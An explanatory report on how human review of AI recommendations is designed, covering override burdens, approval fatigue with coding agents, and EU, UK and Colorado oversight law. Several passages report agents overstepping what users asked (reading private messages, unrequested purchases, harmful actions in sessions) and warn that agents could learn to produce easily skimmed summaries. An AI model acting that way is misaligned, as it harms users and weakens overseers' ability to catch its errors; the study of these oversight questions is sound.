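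More recent evidence is mixed. Tao's students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to explain every decision. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that interrupting people too much can worsen their performance.

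The difference may depend on whether people could have found the right answer by thinking longer. Nearly half of the participants without AI found the ingredient that the AI missed, so a pause could help people use what they already knew. Predicting violence is much harder, and a pause gives the reviewer no new facts. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest interruptions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

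### Asking for reasons whatever the answer

Two-way justification, which requires a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it, can make both choices take equal effort, but it requires a lot of writing. If each reason takes two minutes to write, explaining 1,000 decisions takes about 33 hours. Requiring reasons only for overrides takes just over three hours if people override 10% of recommendations.

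Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases takes just as little time and doesn't favour acceptance. The software selects one case in ten and asks for a reason whatever the reviewer decides. If giving a reason takes two minutes, this adds an average of 12 seconds per decision, whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation.

The chance of having to explain a decision must be the same whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation. An auditor could easily get this wrong by asking for equal numbers of explanations. Suppose reviewers accept 900 recommendations and override 100, and the auditor asks for reasons in 50 cases of each kind. Reviewers then have to explain half of their overrides but fewer than 6% of their acceptances, so a reviewer who wants to avoid writing still has a good reason to accept.

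If reviewers are asked for a reason before the decision is final, they can still change their answer. Writing the reason afterward cannot improve that decision, although expecting that they might be asked for one might.

A one-in-ten sample also collects reasons for only about ten of those 100 overrides, so developers lose most of the comments that could expose faults. An optional comment box would recover some of them, because a doctor annoyed by a faulty rule may complain without being required to.

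An organisation can instead require reasons according to the stakes of the decision. An immigration office could require a reason in every case where detention is possible, whether or not the caseworker detains the person, so that both decisions take the same effort. Requiring a reason only for decisions to detain would push caseworkers towards release, whatever the tool recommends. A country that treats liberty as the default may want that effect, but it should choose it deliberately.

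Fogliato and colleagues propose, but did not test, a narrower rule: radiologists would write a reason when they disagreed with a confident AI about a critical finding. This would save time, but it would still require reasons only for overrides, and in the cases where wrongly accepting the AI's recommendation could do the most damage. In their experiment, seeing the AI first had little effect on whether radiologists reported the critical findings it flagged (67% against 65%). The rule could therefore create pressure to agree with the AI where there had been very little.

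Any of these rules can produce boilerplate. A reviewer who writes "I agree with the assessment" 40 times a day may have stopped reading the files. Better questions require an answer with a fact from the case, such as "Which document did you rely on?" or "What is the strongest reason for the other decision?" Both work equally well whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation.

Boilerplate can also restore the difference in effort between accepting and overriding. If the tool supplies a paragraph supporting its recommendation, someone who accepts can paste it into the box, while someone who overrides has to write their own. The form should reject copied text or ask for something the tool's explanation doesn't contain.

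### Withholding some of the advice

When a tool makes no recommendation, the reviewer has nothing to override. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), which introduced the threshold model described earlier, describes a tool that would recommend the safe action in some cases, the risky action in others, and give a neutral "don't know" in between. The reviewer would face no deviation cost in the neutral cases.

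The earlier hospital example shows how much this could help. Suppose the tool recommends discharge when its measure of danger is in the lowest third, recommends admission when the measure is in the highest third, and otherwise returns "don't know". Mistakes carry the same losses as before, and each override adds a fixed loss. Without the tool, the average loss is 0.375.

| Cost of overriding | Loss with two recommendations | Loss with "don't know" added |
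|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.264 |

Some of the improvement occurs whatever the deviation cost, because three possible messages give the doctor more information than two. The improvement also grows with the deviation cost. At a deviation cost of 3, the original tool is worse than no tool, but adding "don't know" makes it useful again, because the doctor decides freely in a third of cases.

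A tool that shows only a risk score can have the same problem, since a doctor may treat a high score as a recommendation to act. In the 2022 model, hiding scores near the middle of the range can improve decisions even though the doctor has less information. This works only if the hidden range is narrow enough and the doctor doesn't read the missing score as a warning.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond when an AI sometimes withholds advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, recording a choice before each piece of advice. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" for two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two.

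| Changed to the recommended option in the last two decisions | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall for everyone else could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often they followed it when their first choice was poor. That rate fell from 57% to 41% among experts who received advice every time. Among those who had some advice withheld, it was 61% before the withholding began and 67% afterwards.

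The self-rated experts also found the task less tiring when the AI withheld some advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains why the experts stayed receptive, but in their analysis the lower burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

These results do not confirm the 2022 model, which predicts that reviewers will use their own information better when the tool gives no recommendation. Wolczynski and colleagues instead measured what people did later, when the advice returned. They also withheld advice at random, rather than where the AI was least certain, to separate people's reactions from any improvement in the advice.

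All the advice in the experiment was correct, so accepting more of it did no harm. In practice, people who have been told that an AI gives advice only when it can help might also accept more of its mistakes. The self-rated experts did not report clearly higher confidence in the AI, but the experiment did not test how they would respond to bad advice.

The online hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess fits the theory better, because people who received recommendations designed to complement their own judgment did better than either people or the algorithm alone. Designing such recommendations for a workplace requires data on where reviewers make mistakes, as well as on where the tool is uncertain. If reviewers and the tool tend to make mistakes on the same cases, withholding advice leaves reviewers without help on the cases they are worst at.

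### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A tool could also point out facts on both sides without recommending an action. For example, it might show a caseworker that someone has missed two reporting appointments and that a hospital letter covers both dates. There is no recommendation to override, so the screen itself adds no burden for departing from one. This design is meant to get the caseworker to weigh the facts instead of judging whether the tool is usually right.

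Most experiments have instead tested an explanation attached to a verdict. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with people evaluating early-stage innovations for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others saw both the recommendation and a written rationale.

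iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports 2026 results in which recommendations alone improved decisions but adding a rationale did not. People who read rationales were more likely to follow the AI and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by a consulting firm, reports that the 228 evaluators matched the AI's decisions about 54% of the time when working alone and about 75% of the time in both AI groups. The rationales mainly affected the kind of mistake people made. Evaluators who read a persuasive case for rejection turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts thought worth advancing.

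In 2025 the researchers had reported that both AI groups did better than people working alone, so the result for rationales may depend on how they scored the decisions. The result also doesn't show that presenting evidence for and against would fail, because a rationale gives reasons for only one side. The researchers suggest testing screens that give reasons for both.

One group in Green and Chen's experiment saw something closer to a two-sided screen. It showed the algorithm's estimate and which facts had raised or lowered the predicted risk. These participants were no more accurate than people who saw only the estimate. In the loan task they gave the algorithm more weight when it was accurate, but in the bail task they gave it less. Because they still saw a number, the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one.

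Evidence probably has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. "Outstanding asylum claim, see the letter of 4 March" takes a minute to check if the screen links to the letter, whereas checking "The person's overall history suggests a low risk of absconding" may require reading the whole file.

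The choice of evidence can also imply a verdict. If the screen lists five facts for removal and one against, most caseworkers will guess what the tool would recommend. Requiring three facts on each side avoids that, but makes a one-sided case look balanced. Leaving out the verdict also removes useful advice when the tool is good. In the MIT Solve experiment, the plain recommendation was the part that helped.

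### Making it cheap to express doubt

Reviewers often suspect that a recommendation is wrong but aren't sure enough to override it. A "not sure" button lets them send the case to a colleague without giving a reason. This makes it easier to depart from the recommendation, because they don't have to defend a different answer.

In the earlier example, the doctor admitted a patient with a 22% risk of deteriorating only to avoid the deviation cost. Discharge had an expected cost of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for admission. If the doctor can refer the case to a colleague who has the same information but no deviation cost, the colleague discharges the patient. If referral adds 0.05 to the doctor's cost, the total is 0.71, so the doctor prefers referral to an unnecessary admission.

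This works only if the colleague is free to disagree. A second reader who sees the same recommendation, and whose overrides go to the same manager, may give in to the same pressure to accept it. The colleague should therefore review the case blind, as in the audits described earlier.

Optional referral is very different from a rule that a colleague must approve every override. Fogliato and colleagues suggest requiring a second radiologist for some disagreements with the AI, but they did not test this either. Such a rule might catch wrong overrides, but it adds to the burden of overriding the AI. To avoid favouring the AI, the hospital could send the same proportion of agreements as disagreements to a second radiologist.

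In their experiment, radiologists who reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time if they had seen the AI's answers from the start, but only 9% of the time if they had recorded their own answer first. The numbers are small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but recording a judgment first may make people too sure of themselves to use a referral button.

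The main drawback is the time it takes the second reader. If reviewers refer 50 of every 1,000 cases and each takes 20 minutes, the second readings add about 17 hours of work. Reviewers may also refer difficult cases just to get rid of them. Telling reviewers how their referrals turned out would help them learn which doubts were justified, and would discourage such referrals more gently than a limit would.

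The organisation must also decide what happens while a case waits. If the recommended action goes ahead, the button does little for the person affected. If everything stops, a patient may go without an urgent drug, as happened with the hard-stop alert in Philadelphia. A hospital could let the doctor start whichever treatment is easier to reverse while the colleague reads the file.

Another way to make disagreement easier is to collect reasons later. A reviewer overrides with one click, and a developer asks about a sample of decisions at the end of the week. This keeps paperwork out of a busy shift and may produce fuller answers. But people forget details, and someone who knows how the case turned out may describe the original decision as more obvious than it was. If the developer calls only people who overrode, reviewers will learn to expect the call, and overriding will again take more effort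 than accepting. The sample should therefore include acceptances, and the developer should talk to reviewers before the outcome is known if possible.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Evidence | Conditions that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment first | Small gain among members of the public, no clear gain among 19 radiologists | Reviewers have useful information and are willing to reconsider | They may cling to a wrong answer |
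| Delay, or advice on request | Less over-reliance in one experiment, failure of similar methods in another | Reviewers could spot mistakes if they looked | Slower work and fewer right acceptances |
| Reasons for both answers when stakes are high | Fewer wrong acceptances among students | Few cases, serious harm | Writing time and boilerplate |
| Reasons from a random sample | Model only | Many routine cases | Fewer reports of faults |
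| Withholding uncertain advice | Model, and an experiment that withheld advice at random | The tool can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and reviewers do better in those cases | No help with some hard cases |
| Evidence for and against | Indirect and mixed | Facts that reviewers can check quickly | Loss of a useful recommendation |
| One-click doubt and a second reader | Model only | A qualified colleague is available and waiting is safe | Staff time and delay |

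The choice also depends on how good the reviewers are. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm, and asking them to commit to an answer first could have made them more attached to their mistakes. Withholding advice or making overrides easier would also have given their judgment more influence. Such a court would gain more from requiring judges to tie their reasons to facts known to predict misconduct. Recording a judgment first is better suited to the child-welfare workers who noticed faulty scores, because they had relevant information of their own.

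Some designs also work against each other when combined. If every case required a first answer, a delay and a written reason, busy staff would probably learn to click through all three. An office with thousands of routine recommendations could instead ask for first answers on a small random sample and reasons on a separate sample, and let anyone refer a doubtful case with one click. On the remaining cases, accepting and overriding would each take one click.

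## Approving the work of AI assistants and agents

Refusing an AI's work can take far more effort than accepting it, even when each takes one click. A loan officer who overrides a recommendation has settled the case, but someone who refuses finished work still needs the work done. People who use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by editing files, running commands or sending messages, make this kind of choice many times a day, without having to justify a refusal.

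### Counting the clicks

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, it stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic gives an example in its documentation, where the agent wants to run a project's tests and the user has four options:

- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user
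- No

Choosing "No" is as quick as choosing "Yes", but it stops the agent's work. To refuse the command and keep the agent going, the user has to open a comment field, type a reason and submit it. This resembles override-only justification, except that the agent needs the reason immediately to work out what to do instead.

The menu also lets users save an approval but not a refusal. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. To stop the agent from ever running the command, a user has to write a rule somewhere else, such as in a separate permissions menu.

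Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic lists two ways to approve the plan and one way to refuse it, which is to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Users can also edit the plan themselves.

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, users review an agent's edits after it has made them. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, they can click Keep or Undo for a single change, a whole file or all files. Undoing everything is therefore as quick as keeping everything, but keeping only the good edits takes longer. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* gives the example of a file with ten changes, nine of them correct. The user has to open the file, find the bad change, undo it and keep the rest.

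| | Claude Code, one command | VS Code, ten edits to one file |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | One choice | One click |
| **Accept in part** | Refuse, then type what to do instead | At least three clicks, after finding the bad edit |
| **Refuse** | One choice, which stops the work | One click, which also discards the nine good edits |

The extra clicks matter less than the time spent reading. If each edit takes 20 seconds to read, checking all ten takes more than three minutes, even for a user who finds nothing wrong. Keeping them all without reading them takes a second. The buttons therefore mainly save effort for people who don't check, while a box that asks for a reason adds effort only for people who disagree.

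Users can also accept edits without meaning to. In VS Code, staging a file (marking its changes for the project's saved history) automatically accepts any edits still awaiting review. Changes that the agent makes through terminal commands don't appear in the review list, so someone who checks every item on the list can still miss some changes.

### What approval rates show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

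Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most commands may be harmless. The rise from 93% could be due to less careful users, better agents, or a different mix of prompts.

Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. They probably do, but "keep planning" is also the normal way to ask for a small change, so many of these rejections may be requests for revisions. Users have much less to revise in a command to run tests.

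Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the right answer was known. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

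Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, with a catch rate this low, an approval is weak evidence that anyone read the command.

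The 97% figure also leaves out people who have turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. VS Code shows users a warning the first time they choose a setting that skips approvals, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

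Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, respondents skim routine requests partly to save attention for risky ones.

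Users who approve fewer steps may be paying just as much attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

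People also miss mistakes in finished work, even when they think they have checked it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks the agent's code had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

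Successful participants spent almost twice as long on the task as the others (10.8 minutes against 5.8). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log that counts clicks and messages could therefore make less careful reviewers look busier.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), argues that overseeing agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. People who hand work to an agent get less practice at doing it, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. They also lose track of how the agent reached its result. They have to pursue their own goal while judging plans, commands and output that arrive faster than they can read them. Because the agent usually needs no correction, approving becomes a habit.

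Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, they may train agents to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

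For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, but found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and had to review it again after each correction. To save time, some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Dissanayake's participants had the same problem with checks that passed.

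Mitchell and colleagues also cite an observational study of endoscopists who may have lost skill after using AI, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity. In both cases, people were doing a task with AI help, not overseeing an agent. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session and could disappear after a night's sleep. To show that oversight itself causes a lasting decline, researchers would need to test the same overseers repeatedly over months, including on work without AI.

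In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse overseer, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. But participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. At least in the short run, people can get better at overseeing an agent if they find out what they missed.

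### Adding friction on purpose

Mitchell and colleagues want agents to interrupt people to make them think. Several of their proposals are forms of cognitive forcing. People would record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, choose whether to see its output at all, and answer questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" That question would reverse the usual rule by asking for a reason when someone accepts a recommendation rather than when they override it. They also suggest offering several options before a consequential action, so that the user has to choose between them instead of just saying yes.

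To avoid adding interruptions everywhere, one proposal would let agents do some things without approval, have software check whatever doesn't need human judgment, and group related actions so that a person can review them together. Grouping helps people see how the changes fit together, but it may also bring back the accept-all button. Removing that button might not be enough, since doing so made little difference in Tao's trial with students.

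Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers give staff breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them practice regularly without AI, and end output targets that discourage checking. They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers are still alert. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed half of the hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results suggest that a planted error might keep reviewers alert only briefly.

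Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures together. They acknowledge that users may dislike friction and that employers could use monitoring data to judge staff performance. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adapting harder, but people may still adapt.

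### Fewer and better-chosen questions

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic's auto mode stops asking people about most actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but that comparison doesn't include how often it blocked harmless ones. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and has since done the same for interactive sessions on its other plans.

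Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users choose the mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams.

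These results support letting software make routine decisions, but they don't show that people think harder about the questions they are still asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking travel and answering email. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, like reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

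One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model screened the actions, so eight harmless ones went ahead automatically and people decided on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Model chose the questions | User wrote rules |
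|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved when asked about an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Cutting the questions from 18 to 10 saved a little time but did not make people more discerning. The difference between 60% and 54% could easily be due to chance. Rules did worse because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", and users then approved most of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

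Approving an action here was not always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The session was also too short to test approval fatigue fully, since the lowest catch rate in Anthropic's experiment came after 50 or more prompts. Asking fewer questions might make much more difference over a full working day.

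People in Yan's first group blocked 60% of overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers caught less than 14% of dangerous commands. The experiments differ in many ways, including that Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and almost two in five of the actions overreached. Reviewers may do better when they can easily understand a request and often find something to refuse. Removing routine prompts makes the remaining ones more likely to deserve a refusal, but doesn't make them easier to understand.

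What users are asked probably matters too. A user may not know whether a long shell command is safe, but knows better than any software what they wanted done, so it makes sense to ask about plans and about actions outside the original request. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing clearly whether an action can be reversed, and letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Approving a plan still doesn't check the work that follows, so the developers who treated a good plan as proof of good work would need to be asked again once there is a result to examine.

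## What the law asks of human review

The main rules on human review in the EU, Britain and the United States do not specify whether an organisation may ask for reasons only from reviewers who disagree with a tool. Most require that reviewers be able to disagree, which a log of overrides can help to prove. Some also require reviewers to think before they agree, but the log gives almost no evidence of that. When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, an approval click may be all the organisation can show a court or regulator that asks whether a person really made the decision.

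### EU rules on oversight and on bank overrides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, including remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

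These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but an amending regulation postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

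Article 14 gives people the ability to override AI recommendations but sets no limit on how much effort or blame an override may involve. A caseworker who has to write two paragraphs each time they reject a recommendation can still reject it. A lawyer could argue that a heavy enough burden stops oversight from being "effective", but would have to base the argument on that one general word.

The requirement about automation bias is harder to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer using the system decides how long the queue is, who reads the reasons and whether staff have targets. The trial with AI-trained doctors also suggested that awareness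 of the bias may not help much.

An override log would help an organisation show that its override button works and that staff use it, but not that staff were alert to automation bias when they accepted a recommendation.

The EU's bank capital rules, described earlier, require banks to record overrides and analyse how those loans performed. This is close to an override-only record, but it is less one-sided than it looks because a bank eventually learns whether the loans without overrides defaulted too.

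Suppose a model puts 10,000 loans in a grade where it expects 2% to default, and staff move 1,000 of them to a riskier grade. If 3.5% of the moved loans default, staff were right that those loans were riskier than the model predicted. If 3% of the remaining 9,000 default, the model also underestimated their risk, and staff didn't correct it. The bank can see this without written reasons for accepting a grade, but it can't tell which of the 9,000 a more careful banker would have moved.

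The rules do add to the deviation cost, because only bankers who change grades build up a personal record for someone to examine.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given people in Britain safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The organisation must tell them about the decision, let them give their side and challenge the outcome, and have a person step in if they ask (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted the article.

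The safeguards for automated decisions, which include a right to human intervention, do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when AI materially influenced the outcome. **Meaningful human involvement** legally requires a person to consider the decision, not merely confirm it. If an officer has properly considered someone's claim, there is less need for a right to human intervention. But if the officer only clicked "accept" and the organisation calls that meaningful, the claimant gets neither a considered decision nor the safeguards meant to replace one. The organisation also has less work to do if that description is accepted.

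An override log is poor evidence for such a claim. It shows that officers considered the cases in which they disagreed with the tool, but it leaves out claimants for whom they accepted its recommendation. The complaint about IPIC is based on the same gap. The safeguards themselves don't limit the burden of disagreeing, but a reviewer who finds that burden too great to disagree is hardly involved in a meaningful way.

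The data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, says that where human involvement is meaningful, the organisation must make clear to the person affected how and why a reviewer reached a judgment with AI help. This applies whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation, so an organisation that collects reasons only for rejections would have to reconstruct the reasons for acceptances afterwards. The ICO also wants organisations to train staff to avoid both relying on AI too much and distrusting it too much, so it does not treat a high override rate as a sign of good review.

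Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view in a report of 14 September 2026, though its recommendations to the government are not law. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's conclusion that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Taken literally, this standard is demanding, because reviewers who see a recommendation first are likely to be influenced by it, and should be if the advice is good.

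Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time they have, and that an override provides little assurance if the organisation discourages its use in practice. Crick also cites a 2022 review of 41 policies requiring human oversight, in which Ben Green argued that the policies often rely on people to do a job that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. If Green is right, removing the burden on overrides would make human review more independent but not necessarily much better.

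### Must officials check the tool itself?

Huq argues that officials who rely on AI have a duty under British public law to find out whether it is reliable. This duty does not depend on whether human involvement was meaningful.

The duty comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and had to select pupils for them before term began. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan for comprehensive schools, partly because teachers were threatening not to help with the selection. But he had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

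Huq applies this to AI in three steps. An authority must have the information it needs for a rational decision. If it relies heavily on a recommendation, the tool's suitability for the task and its error rate may be central to that decision. The authority should therefore examine the tool as well as the facts of the case, and do so more thoroughly the more it relies on the tool.

Such claims are hard to win, however. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that the authority mainly decides for itself what to look into. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where basic rights are at risk, while Huq thinks the existing test can adapt. Both are arguing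 about how courts should decide. Under the present test, an authority that had tested its tool even moderately well would probably survive a challenge.

An override log could matter a good deal under this duty. If caseworkers had rejected 30 recommendations in a month because the tool missed asylum claims, the authority would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to investigate. An empty log would do little to help the authority defend itself. The duty doesn't reduce the burden on caseworkers who disagree with the tool, but it makes the authority, which can run an audit, responsible for testing the tool, rather than caseworkers who have a queue of cases to decide.

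### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law gives companies the strongest reason to keep records of when reviewers agree with AI recommendations. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. A tool does this if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

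Companies must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask for a human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

In California, a company can avoid similar rules that start on the same day by having someone properly review the output. This person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that Colorado has no such exemption, and that an output will usually be more than a trivial factor in the decision because otherwise there would be little reason to use the tool.

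On 19 November 2026 the state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central one: the state presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. The company can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
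- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to do so

Evidence that the decision went against the tool's output also counts.

The rules include the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the candidate with the highest score.

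Overriding the tool is itself some evidence of independent judgment, whereas a manager who accepts its recommendation needs other evidence. The usual practice of recording reasons only for overrides therefore documents the decisions that least need it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) advises employers to consider documenting how people evaluate AI outputs, in case they have to show that a decision was independent.

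Automatically recording how long the manager spends on each case could help show whether they had enough time. This adds no work and applies equally to acceptances and overrides.

Businesses objected to earlier drafts. The presumption in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) applied only when the decision was consistent with the output. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation, since it applied to a trained reviewer who had reached the same answer independently. The objection is fair, because a careful reviewer with an accurate tool will agree with it nearly every time. According to Staney and Barnes & Thornburg, the adopted rules apply the presumption if the reviewer has merely seen the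 output. This no longer singles out reviewers who agree, but it widens the presumption.

The August notice offered two versions of the rule. One expressly accepted a judgment recorded before the decision-maker could see the output, as in the judgment-first design described earlier. The department later developed the other version, which focuses on independent review. A recorded first judgment would presumably still be useful evidence of independent review.

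Of the rules discussed here, the October draft came closest to addressing pressure on staff not to disagree. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), one consideration was whether a company told staff in its internal materials to treat the output as authoritative. A target like naviHealth's would have counted against a company, but a menu of rejection reasons probably would not have, unless the accompanying instructions implied that rejecting the output was a failure.

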